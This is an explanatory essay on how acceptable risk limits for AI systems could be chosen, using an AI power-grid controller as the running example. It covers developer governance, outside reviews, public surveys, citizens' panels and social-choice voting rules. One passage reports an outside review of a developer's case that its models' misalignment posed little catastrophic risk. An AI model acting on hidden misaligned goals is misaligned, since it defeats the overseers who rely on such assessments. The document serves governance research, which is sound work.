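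Another argument for this is that a developer that chose its own threshold cannot blame a regulator if the threshold turns out to be wrong, and it may accept financial losses to avoid that. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had its Mythos class of models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, while selected partners used them to strengthen their cyber defences. Amodei thought this probably sacrificed a significant part of a several-month lead. He also said that the company's filters against biological weapons block legitimate biologists, and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive.

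A company guided only by the small model above would have had less reason to accept these costs, so developers can be more careful than the model predicts. But outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's judgement of how much caution was enough. Better knowledge also doesn't answer the objection that other people bear most of the loss. In the model, a vendor with perfect knowledge and £100 million to lose still chooses a limit a hundred times too loose.

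### Boards and outside reviewers

One reply to this objection is to give people with less to gain a share in the decision. ARIA asked researchers for rules of this kind that AI organisations could adopt in their bylaws. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, as Fortune reported in October 2026 from the company's filing to go public. Such trustees do not profit directly from a looser limit, so they can more easily weigh the full £10 billion. But their control is incomplete, because a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and the trust's powers can be amended.

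The trustees also have a limited part in ordinary decisions about risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each risk report and make the final decision on development and release, and only then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must both give their approval when the company relies heavily on a comparison with its rivals. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

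Employees are another check. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. These procedures depend on people feeling able to use them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which he argued that the industry's problem went deeper than specific rules, to its culture.

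Outside reviewers can test a developer's reasoning without sharing its profits. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's first risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to amend the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early 2026 pilot that extended outside assessment to agents used inside Google, Meta and OpenAI.

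In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's argument that misalignment in its models posed little catastrophic risk (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they credited this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. A developer can therefore rate its risk correctly using an argument that would fail for a more capable model.

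Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions, but a developer that can suppress criticism has an advantage even if it never uses that power. Under the policy, a full external review would have better terms. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, the trust must approve them, and they may publish anything that is not confidential. Such a review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a report has significant redactions and covers models that have crossed the research threshold. The November decision should make required reviews more common.

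Redaction would be a particular problem for verified systems. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's November study. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate. A grid vendor could make a similar case for keeping its world model secret, since publishing it would reveal trade secrets and the grid's weak points. Outsiders could then confirm that the certificate was valid without knowing which storms it covered.

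Reviewers without legal powers can only publish their objections. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Governments could give that task to regulators or licensed private overseers.

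## Asking the public: surveys, citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Regulators, standards committees and developers choose risk limits on behalf of other people. A government could instead ask those people directly, most cheaply through a survey. A citizens' assembly, which takes longer, asks a mini-public (a group chosen by lot to mirror the population) to hear evidence and agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll uses a similar group but doesn't require agreement. Its organisers survey the members before and after they discuss the subject, and report how their opinions changed.

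### Whose judgement of risk should count

In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use statistics rather than surveys to work out which risks the public accepts. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with their benefits, assuming that society had already settled on acceptable levels of risk. He concluded that people tolerate risks roughly 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when someone else imposes them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) revisits Starr's work and argues that AI safety frameworks still do not adequately address how safe is safe enough.

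HSE reasoned similarly when it based its upper limit for workers on the risks of dangerous jobs. But behaviour reveals tolerance only if people know the risk and have an alternative. A household cannot switch to a different national grid, so continuing to pay its bill does not show how many blackouts it would accept.

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered existing risks too high, which undermined Starr's assumption. Two qualities explained much of how they saw a risk: dread, which was strongest for dangers that seemed catastrophic and fatal, and how new or poorly understood the danger was. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study online with 83 Americans. The ranking of risks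 had hardly changed, but dread had more influence than before and was more closely tied to whether people had chosen the risk and could control it.

Slovic (1987) argued that the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts' and included legitimate concerns that expert assessments tended to omit. A count of expected deaths, for example, leaves out whether people consented to a danger and whether those who bear it also benefit. Friedman (2014) found some support for this in a survey of 3,000 Americans, who compared 100 life-threatening risks in pairs. The respondents' priorities mainly reflected their judgements about which victims deserve more protection and where government should intervene, rather than mistakes about the size of the dangers.

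The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took the other side in *Risk and Reason* (2002), arguing that public alarm often comes from ordinary errors. Vivid accidents come to mind easily, strong emotion leads people to ignore probability, and people overlook the new dangers a precaution can create. He wanted experts to quantify costs and benefits as a check on these errors. He accepted that how a risk is distributed can matter too, but wanted officials to justify any departure from the calculation.

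Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi made a related argument in *Risk Within Reason* (1990), writing that people have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, although the second is 100 times larger. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, Linnerooth-Bayer questioned their broader complaint that officials overreact to rare but frightening disasters.

Much of this dispute disappears for a verified grid controller, because the verifier calculates how likely a blackout is. The public would only judge matters of value, such as whether one national blackout is worse than many local power cuts totalling the same number of lost hours. Zeckhauser and Viscusi's objection is harder to answer. A person may have good values and still be unable to express them as a choice between risks of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷.

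### What surveys have measured

Most polls about AI record concern. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. This is good evidence that people want limits, but it doesn't show what limits they want. Someone who would accept a risk of one in a million could give the same answers as someone who would accept only one in a billion.

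*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) came a little closer by asking people whether they would accept the risks of using generative AI for legal tasks. Respondents rated the severity of the scenario's risks at 3.02 out of 5 on average, and the researchers analysed what made people more or less willing to accept them. Such a study can show developers which features worry people most, but a rating of 3 doesn't correspond to any value of ε.

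A 2025 survey of 933 Australians is one of the few to ask how much risk from AI people would tolerate. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reported that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he put the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. He argued that experts assess the risk from AI as at least 4,000 times higher.

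That answer still doesn't give an ε for the grid controller, because it is a limit per flight and the controller runs continuously. Treating each hour of operation as a flight gives a limit of one in 30 million per hour, while treating each year as a flight gives one in 263 billion per hour, which is 8,760 times stricter. Respondents were also thinking of deaths, whereas the controller's specification counts falls in frequency. Someone would have to convert flights to hours and deaths to falls in frequency, and their choices could greatly change the limit without contradicting the 94%.

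In the same survey, four in five respondents would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

If the other half would accept a 1% risk, the median tolerated probability for those benefits is about 1%. This is 300,000 times the aviation figure that almost everyone in the same sample endorsed. The two answers are not strictly inconsistent, since one concerns a single flight and the other a single bargain for all humanity. But a minister or campaigner could quote whichever result supports the limit they want, loose or strict. The answers to the 1% question also don't show whether those who refused would have accepted a 0.1% risk or no risk at all.

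Fox-Glassman and Weber used a method that avoids tiny probabilities. They defined a risk as acceptable when making the activity safer would not be worth the cost. Participants marked each activity as too risky, acceptable or safer than necessary, then said how many times safer it would have to be, or how many times riskier it could become. On average they wanted nuclear power to be about 2.6 times safer and electric power 1.1 to 1.2 times safer, while commercial aviation could be somewhat riskier. If a factor of 1.2 were applied to NESO's estimate of 3.8 frequency drops to 48.8 Hz per million hours, the limit would be about 3.2. This is only an illustration, because participants were judging deaths from electricity, including those of coal miners, rather than blackouts.

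The answers were also erratic. Participants wanted skiing to be between 7 and 12 times safer but considered the risk of handguns roughly acceptable. They wanted cars to be 7.9 times safer if they had just rated risks, but 4.7 times safer if they had just rated benefits. With about 40 people in each group, some of that difference could be chance. Participants were told in the instructions that the exercise was "a difficult, if not impossible, task".

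### Why the answers shift

People's answers depend partly on what they have just read. *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (SciTechDaily, 2025) describes three online experiments that political scientists at the University of Zurich ran with more than 10,000 people in the US and UK. Participants became more afraid of AI catastrophes after reading about them, but remained more worried about present harms such as bias and job losses. A survey that opened with a description of a national blackout could therefore produce a stricter ε than one that opened with electricity bills.

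The format of the question can matter too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. Much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend, and AI also advanced between the two surveys. The format may also have contributed, because the audience picked from a list of ranges while the AI researchers entered their own numbers, and people who are unsure may settle on the middle of a list.

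Tiny probabilities are harder still. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* summarises a 2024 survey of 1,141 adults that preceded the one Noetel described. In the discussion below it, one of the researchers doubted that most people, including the researcher, are good at calibrating probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. A limit of one in a million per hour, or 0.0001%, is below that range. The researcher also didn't know whether making the trade-offs more prominent would have changed the answers.

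Some people may not connect probability with risk. According to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, a representative sample of Germans rated the likelihood and risk of many possible effects of AI, and the two ratings had little or no correlation. Respondents like these could name the highest probability they would tolerate, but the number might mean very little.

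### A mini-public for the grid controller

A mini-public gives people time and help to understand the number they are choosing. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* and its successors asked for dozens of judgements in one sitting, whereas a panel could spend several weekends on a single limit. The process for the grid controller could run as follows.

Ofgem would first write the remit, the question the panel must answer. Ofgem might ask how often an AI controller may let frequency fall to 48.8 Hz, given what each stricter limit would cost. An independent organisation would then run the process, so that neither Ofgem nor the vendor could choose the members or edit their conclusions.

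The organisers would write to perhaps 20,000 households picked at random. They would then draw 100 people by lot from those who volunteered, so that the group matched the population in age, sex, region, education and income. People who depend on medical equipment at home might get only one or two seats, although a blackout could kill them. The organisers could call some of them as witnesses, so that the panel heard their evidence and remained as representative as before.

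Next, experts with opposing views would present evidence. The vendor could explain the savings, NESO the existing risk, and an independent engineer the weaknesses of the world model. They would have to agree in advance on a sheet of figures, or list exactly where they disagreed, because members cannot settle a technical dispute in a weekend. The sheet should express each limit as a frequency that people can picture:

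| Limit on violations | Average time between violations | Grids with a violation within 20 years, out of 1,000 | Yearly saving per household (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 per million hours (NESO's estimate of today's risk) | 30 years | 490 | £12 |
| 1 per million hours | 114 years | 160 | £10 |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 1,140 years | 17 | £7 |
| 1 per 100 million hours | 11,400 years | 2 | £2 |

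Organisers can also use the table to show members what their choices imply. Tightening the limit from 1 violation per million hours to 1 per 10 million costs a household £60 over 20 years, so someone who prefers the stricter limit is in effect willing to pay about £400 to avoid one violation. Tightening it tenfold again costs another £100 but prevents far fewer violations, which raises the price of avoiding each one to more than £6,000. A member who finds that price absurd can change their answer. This partly remedies people's insensitivity to small probabilities, because most people can compare £400 with £6,000 more easily than 10⁻⁷ with 10⁻⁸.

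Members would also need to hear about errors in the world model. If there were a 1% chance each year that such an error caused a violation, the last two rows of the table would rise from 17 and 2 grids to about 200 and 180. The panel might then reasonably ask for a better model before paying for a stricter ε.

The panel could account for severity by placing points on a societal risk curve that counts homes losing power instead of deaths. Suppose members would tolerate a power cut to 1 million homes once in 100 years. If they cared only about the average number of homes affected, they would also tolerate a cut to 10 million homes once in 1,000 years, since both average 10,000 homes a year. If they allowed the larger cut only once in 10,000 years, they would be treating it as ten times worse per home. That could be reasonable, because hospitals, water and phone networks may fail together in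 a national blackout. A moderator could ask for members' reasons and record them, so that readers could tell whether the panel had considered the number or chosen it because it sounded strict.

Members would sit at tables of about eight. They would write down a limit privately, discuss it, hear the experts answer their questions and then choose privately again, which makes it harder for one confident speaker to sway the others. The organisers could also test whether framing affects the limits by giving half the tables the one-year figures first and the other half the 20-year figures first. If the two halves' limits differed by a factor of ten, the organisers should report a range rather than a single number.

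Finally, the panel would publish its limit, the spread of answers, the main reasons and any minority view. The median is the simplest way to combine conflicting answers, though there are other formal rules.

A randomly selected panel of 100 can be large enough to estimate the median risk limit that a country's population would choose. If about two-thirds of the population would choose a limit within a factor of ten of the median, the panel's initial median would usually be within a factor of 1.8 of the country's. For a survey of 933 people, the factor would be about 1.2. A badly worded question can change the result by much more than that improvement, so money for a larger sample would often be better spent on explanation. The calculation assumes that people who accept the invitation resemble those who refuse, and it applies only before the members begin to influence one another.

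### What deliberation about AI has produced

No mini-public appears to have set a numerical limit on the risk from an AI system. Existing exercises have mostly produced recommendations about policy or how chatbots should behave. During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024, the government convened 60 citizens chosen by lot, who met over three weekends and presented their views on European AI policy. In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data assembled a People's Panel of 11 members of the public around the 2023 AI Safety Summit. A panel of that size can describe its members' worries, but it is too small to represent a country's tolerance of risk.

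AI companies have commissioned larger exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The same year, Meta held a Community Forum on generative AI with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US, who discussed the subject in small groups and answered surveys before and after the discussions. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Malkin and Alnemr examined the purposes, designs and outcomes of deliberative projects at these three companies and Google.

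The direct results were modest. Anthropic lightly edited the public's principles, trained a research model on them, and later used one of the clauses to train a model it released, according to *Democratic AI is Possible*. Meta's forums inform its policies and products but don't determine them. The exercises showed that large groups can discuss AI in an organised way, which people had reason to doubt. They are weak evidence that a panel could choose ε, because the participants did not work with small probabilities.

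Companies have also consulted the public on subjects where the answers are unlikely to disrupt their plans. How a chatbot behaves matters to its users, but a limit on catastrophic risk could delay a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' safety policies, gives credit for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to tolerate. For at least one developer, it found no evidence of either. Most developers would also have little to ask a panel about, since they still rely mostly on capability thresholds, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out.

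A sponsor that writes the remit can steer the result without interfering in the discussion. A grid vendor could ask a panel how much warning customers should get before a power cut, but never ask how often cuts may happen. It could also offer only limits between one and five violations per million hours, then truthfully report that the public chose the limit. Members chosen by lot are hard to lobby because nobody knows in advance who they will be and they serve only once. The organisation that pays for the process, writes the briefing and selects the experts is much easier to lobby. If the remit and evidence were open to public challenge before the panel met, critics could object in time to change them.

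AI tools can now summarise contributions from thousands of people, so a process need not stop at 100 members, but these tools also add another way to influence the outcome. Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that a few private companies control most of them, and that automatic summaries tend to understate disagreement and omit uncommon views. In a consultation on the grid, a summary could put the concerns of the few people whose medical equipment needs constant power under a general category such as "reliability". A vendor of grid controllers might also buy the summary from the company that supplied the AI in its product.

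### How much authority the answer carries

Weinberg also repeats a common criticism, that citizens deliberate and make recommendations, and then nobody can trace what effect they had. The Democracy Levels framework, which Ovadya and colleagues set out in *Democratic AI is Possible*, makes this easier to see. It grades how much power an authority has handed over, from none at L0 to control of the whole process at L5:

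| Level | What the public process does | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Ofgem or the vendor sets ε alone |
| L1 | Informs the authority | A panel recommends an ε, and Ofgem uses the advice as it sees fit |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that applies by default | The panel's ε applies unless Ofgem vetoes or amends it under rules set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's ε applies if it is feasible, and Ofgem has no veto |
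| L4 | Starts automatically and binds | A major revision of the estimated risk triggers a new binding panel |
| L5 | Governs the process as well | Democratic bodies also decide when and how panels meet |

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's exercise and Meta's forums at L1. Anthropic could have reached L2 by committing in advance to how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles. The go/no-go gate in ARIA's 2024 plan was at L3 or above on one reading and at L1 on the other.

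A high level doesn't make a process democratic in every respect. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation of posts, is at L4 for individual posts because its rulings bind the company, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Giving binding power to a poor process could lock in a bad decision, so the framework also assesses quality, including whether members are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the authority can legally bind itself.

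Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision burdens third parties, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. A grid controller meets all three conditions. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that power could be shared over safety thresholds for AI releases and over the decisions of AI systems that help run large-scale infrastructure.

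Ofgem could move to L1 immediately by commissioning a panel. L3 would probably require legislation, since a British public authority cannot normally hand its statutory discretion to someone else. L2 looks like the most useful level. Ofgem would keep the final decision but publish, before the panel met, the grounds on which it might depart from the result. These could include that no available controller can meet the limit, or that the evidence has changed. A change as large as NESO's 2025 revision would be a good reason to reconvene the panel. If Ofgem rejected the panel's ε for any other reason, panel members and anyone else could object that the reason was not on the published list.

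## Combining conflicting risk tolerances into one decision

People who have heard the same evidence can still disagree about ε, whether they sit on a citizens' panel or represent vendors and hospitals. A regulator that wants one number from them needs a rule for combining their answers. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual opinions into decisions, compares such rules and how each affects the people whose preferred value is not chosen.

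Suppose ten stakeholders in the grid controller each name the loosest limit they would accept, in violations per million hours. Their answers are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and each of them also accepts anything stricter. Ofgem adopts the loosest limit that at least a share α (alpha) of the group accepts:

| Share who must accept (α) | Limit (violations per million hours) | Average time between violations |
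|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 29 years |
| 50% | 0.8 | 140 years |
| 60% | 0.5 | 230 years |
| 80% | 0.1 | 1,140 years |
| 90% | 0.05 | 2,280 years |
| 100% | 0.01 | 11,400 years |

Every limit in the table is one person's answer. If half must accept the limit, Ofgem adopts the fifth-highest answer, and if 80% must accept it, the eighth-highest. The limit is always a percentile of the answers, so whoever chooses α also chooses ε. Raising α from 50% to 90% makes the limit 16 times stricter, even though the answers are the same. A vendor who had seen the answers could seek a looser limit by campaigning for simple majority rule, without mentioning blackouts. Ofgem should therefore fix α, and publish its reasons, before it collects any answers.

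Courts have a similar problem when they judge conduct by the standards of a community. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller (2025) proposed that each person state a range of acceptable conduct, and that the collective range run from one percentile of the lower ends to another percentile of the upper ends. Ranges make sense for the grid too, because a household might reject a very strict limit that raises its bills. Suppose one person accepts limits between 1 and 6 violations per million hours, another between 2 and 3, and a third between 4 and 5. A majority accepts 2.5 and 4.5, but only one person accepts 3.5. Miller's median rule avoids this gap by using the median lower end and the median upper end, which gives a single range from 2 to 5.

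If a group wants broad agreement that a limit is strict enough and broad agreement that it is affordable, no limit may qualify. For example, if Ofgem requires eight of ten stakeholders to find the limit strict enough, it can require at most three to find it affordable and still be sure that some limit meets both requirements.

Percentiles also resist exaggeration. The average of the ten answers above is about 1.2, and the most tolerant stakeholder could raise it to about 4.8 by answering 40 instead of 4. The same lie would not change the median, because 4 was already above it. Miller proved that percentile rules are the only ones that treat everyone alike, give nobody a reason to lie, and shift the result by the same amount when all the answers shift equally. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests median-based procedures for setting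 numerical thresholds for AI, partly for this reason.

However, the guarantee covers only people who report the result they most want and are less happy the further the outcome is from it. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) calls such preferences single-peaked. The loosest limit someone would accept can differ from the limit they want. A hospital that would accept 0.5 but prefers 0.01 has a reason to report 0.01. With α at 80%, that answer would tighten the result from 0.1 to 0.05. Ofgem could reduce this incentive by asking for preferred limits and stating the cost of each, but it would then be measuring preference instead of tolerance, and Miller points out that someone may judge an act permissible and still want it banned.

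### Three grounds for refusing consent

Percentile rules need options that can be ranked on a single scale from strict to loose. Plans for a grid controller may not fit on one scale, because they can also differ in which districts lose power first, how much backup they keep and what they cost. One majority may then prefer plan A to plan B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

The best-known result on this problem is Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, recounted in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). Arrow proved that if a rule turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, follows unanimous preferences, and compares two options without regard to the others, it must copy one person's ranking. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, describes a related obstacle for decisions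 about risk. There may be no coherent way to combine people's beliefs and preferences when they differ enough in both. A shared world model removes some of the differences in belief, but only among people who trust it.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should consent to and leaves the final choice among them for later. One example in this ARIA-funded work is deciding which actions an automated energy grid may take without human approval. In the model, each person scores the options and states which ones are acceptable. Society can then consent to all, some or none of the options.

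They give three reasons to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately harms a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

The α-threshold rule addresses weak support by accepting every option that at least a share α of people approve. Dong and colleagues proved that only rules of this kind have four properties: each option is decided independently of the rest, two options that each person values equally get the same result, it doesn't matter who cast which vote, and one more approval never causes an accepted option to be rejected. The proof holds for every α, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Dong and colleagues say only that some uses may demand 90% approval, while 40% may be enough for others.

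An approval count treats three people who mildly dislike a plan for different reasons the same as three who all consider it the worst on offer. To protect a united minority, Dong and colleagues define the Disapproval Veto Core, which is the set of options that no group can block. A group S, out of n people, blocks an option if none of its members approves it and

share of all options that every member of S prefers to it > 1 − |S|/n

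where |S| is the number of people in the group. A third of the population can therefore block roughly the worst third of the options, provided its members agree on which those are.

The rule adapts the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981 and Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) restate in *k-Approval Veto*. Moulin's version uses only rankings. Dong and colleagues describe a case in which it selects an option that nobody approves, even though all but one person approve each of the other options. Their own rule blocks that option as well as the others, so there is no option left to choose.

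The requirement that a group agree on the better options protects compromises. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) uses an example with two voters and three options to show that, without this requirement, voters can veto every option. The voters could be a resident who prefers stricter limits and a vendor who prefers looser ones, choosing between a strict, a medium and a loose limit. The resident vetoes the loose limit and the vendor vetoes the strict one. Together they veto the medium limit, because each of them prefers another limit to it.

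The Disapproval Veto Core has no minimum level of support, so it can include an option that hardly anyone approves. Dong and colleagues therefore propose the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which compares the size of the group with the number of people who approve the option instead of with the whole population:

share of all options that every member of S prefers to it > 1 − |S| / number who approve it

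As before, members of the group must not approve the option. An option with no approvals fails automatically. If more than half the population rejects an option, the right-hand side is negative, so that majority can always block it.

### A minority veto on the grid

Suppose the vendor offers five plans for sharing out power cuts in a shortage. Plan A, the cheapest, always disconnects rural districts first. Seven of the ten stakeholders approve it. The other three live in those districts. They reject Plan A and rank it below all four other plans, which make up 80% of the options.

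If consent requires 60% approval, plan A passes. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, three people out of ten can block a plan if they all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 70% of the menu. The rural stakeholders meet this condition, so they can block plan A. If each of them preferred only two plans to plan A, they could agree on at most 40% of the menu, and plan A would pass.

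The agreement that objectors need falls as their number grows. The figures below assume that everyone else approves plan A and that all the objectors rank it last:

| Objectors out of ten | Agreement needed, Disapproval Veto Core | Agreement needed, Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Can they block plan A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 90% | More than 89% | No |
| 2 | More than 80% | More than 75% | Only under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
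| 3 | More than 70% | More than 57% | Yes, under both |
| 4 | More than 60% | More than 33% | Yes, under both |
| 6 | More than 40% | No minimum | Yes, under both |

New objectors can weaken a veto under the Disapproval Veto Core. If five more people join the ten, and all five reject plan A but prefer only one other plan to it, the three rural stakeholders become a fifth of the group. To block plan A, they must now prefer more than 80% of the menu to it. They prefer exactly 80%, so plan A passes. The newcomers cannot have this effect under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, because the number of people who approve plan A is still seven.

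Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs to find clearly better ones. In each comparison, an option is supported by the people who approve it but not the other, plus those who reject both but prefer it. An option survives if it beats or ties with every other option, directly or through a chain of such comparisons. If there is an option that everyone approves, this test eliminates every option that anyone rejects. Applying the test to the options that survive the Approval-Weighted Veto Core deals with all three grounds for refusal.

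If stakeholders judge risk limits without costs, the test can let the most cautious person decide for everyone. All ten of the original stakeholders accept a limit of 0.01, so the test would eliminate every looser limit. Organisers can avoid this by presenting each limit with its cost, so that people can reject 0.01 as too expensive.

### How often the rules fail

Dong and colleagues tried the rules on five datasets. They had 319 cases in which people judged AI answers to ethical questions, 9 surveys from political elections, 60 cases built from a survey about who should receive donated kidneys, 60 built from dilemmas about self-driving cars, and 600 synthetic elections. The failures in two of the datasets were:

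| Rule | Accepted an option without majority approval: AI answers (of 319) | Same failure: kidneys (of 60) | Accepted an option that a minority could block: AI answers (of 319) | Same failure: kidneys (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 | 0 | 50 | 37 |
| Disapproval Veto Core | 52 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here, a minority "could block" an option if the minority met the condition of the Disapproval Veto Core. The definition of the Approval-Weighted Veto Core guarantees its zeros. The experiments are more informative about the simpler rules, which often fail on realistic opinions. In the election surveys, the least popular option that the Disapproval Veto Core accepted typically had 4% approval.

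The Approval-Weighted Veto Core did poorly on the remaining ground for refusal. In 175 of the 319 cases, everyone approved at least one AI answer, but in at least 132 of those 175 the core also accepted an answer that somebody rejected. Adding the pairwise test removed this failure.

None of the datasets covers what probability of harm people would tolerate, and the researchers had to infer some of the approvals. In the kidney survey, people said how much weight eight features of a patient should carry, and the researchers counted a positive total as approval. People who face real blackouts could be more or less united in their objections than these data suggest.

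### Asking only for yes or no

Ranking every plan is demanding, and organisations that must sign off a system usually just accept or reject it. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), also funded by ARIA, describes a method that asks stakeholders only yes-or-no questions and looks for a mixture of options they all accept. For example, an operator could send 90% of requests to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a more robust one.

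Each stakeholder has a private score between 0 and 1 for every option, and a bar that the mixture's average score must reach. Choo and colleagues give an example with three stakeholders and three options. On the grid, the options could be a money-saving controller, a balanced one and a cautious one.

| | Money-saving | Balanced | Cautious | Bar | Score of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
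| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single controller passes. Stakeholders 2 and 3 reject the money-saving one, stakeholder 3 rejects the balanced one, and stakeholders 1 and 2 reject the cautious one. But all three accept the mixture (0.25, 0.60, 0.15), which means 25% money-saving, 60% balanced and 15% cautious. For stakeholder 3 the score is

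0.25 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.32

which is just above the bar of 0.3.

The organisers do not know these scores at the start, so they propose a mixture and ask each stakeholder in turn whether they would accept it. When someone refuses, the organisers ask that person about blends of an option they accept and an option they reject, halving the interval after each answer to find the point where the person switches from rejecting to accepting. Ten answers narrow this point to about a thousandth of the range. From a few such points, the organisers can calculate every mixture that the person would accept. They then propose a new mixture that suits everyone they have questioned in this way, and repeat the process.

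In the worst case, the number of questions has two parts. One grows with the square of the number of stakeholders, and the other with the number of stakeholders multiplied by the number of options. The second part also rises slowly as the answers need to be more precise. If the number of stakeholders far exceeds the cube of the number of options, a randomised version questions only a small fraction of them in detail, on average. Guessing correctly who will object saves further questions, and a wrong guess does not make the result wrong. But under any method, the number of questions grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders. Ten organisations judging four plans could answer that many questions, but a whole country would need a mini-public to answer on its behalf.

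Sometimes the method proves that no acceptable mixture exists. If one stakeholder insists on at least 60% of the money-saving controller and another on at least 60% of the cautious one, no mixture can satisfy both. Whenever agreement is impossible, the demands of a small group of stakeholders, no larger than the number of options, are enough to prove it. Organisers can therefore identify a set of conflicting demands.

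The proof covers only the options under consideration. Choo and colleagues conclude that designers should change the set of options, for instance by adding a safer operating mode, rather than search longer for a compromise. As in bargaining, the performance bars can also depend on what happens if no compromise is found.

Unanimity gives every stakeholder a veto, so one who rejects every option makes agreement impossible. Choo and colleagues considered an alternative, which is to choose the mixture that the most stakeholders accept. They proved that finding this mixture is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently.

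### Who counts and who writes the menu

All these rules start from a list of stakeholders. Conitzer and colleagues would ideally include everyone the AI system affects. Where that is impractical, they suggest a representative sample or elected delegates, with others speaking for small children.

Adding stakeholders can change ε directly. Suppose five industry bodies join the original ten stakeholders, and each accepts up to 4 violations per million hours. The limit that half the group accepts loosens from 0.8 to 2, though none of the original ten has changed their answer. If everyone had to accept the limit, the five would not change it, but a single newcomer who accepted only 0.001 would make it ten times stricter.

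Equal votes may not be fair either. Bachmann and colleagues note that an AI system can affect some stakeholders more than others, and that those it affects more may deserve more weight. They want the weights to be set democratically, for example by a deliberative council with expert advisers.

The veto rules do little for very small groups. If there are five plans and everyone else approves the one a group likes least, the group can block that plan only if it makes up more than a fifth of the population under the Disapproval Veto Core, or more than a sixth under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core. People who depend on medical equipment at home are a far smaller share than that, so they would need extra weight, a separate veto or a legal limit that no vote can override.

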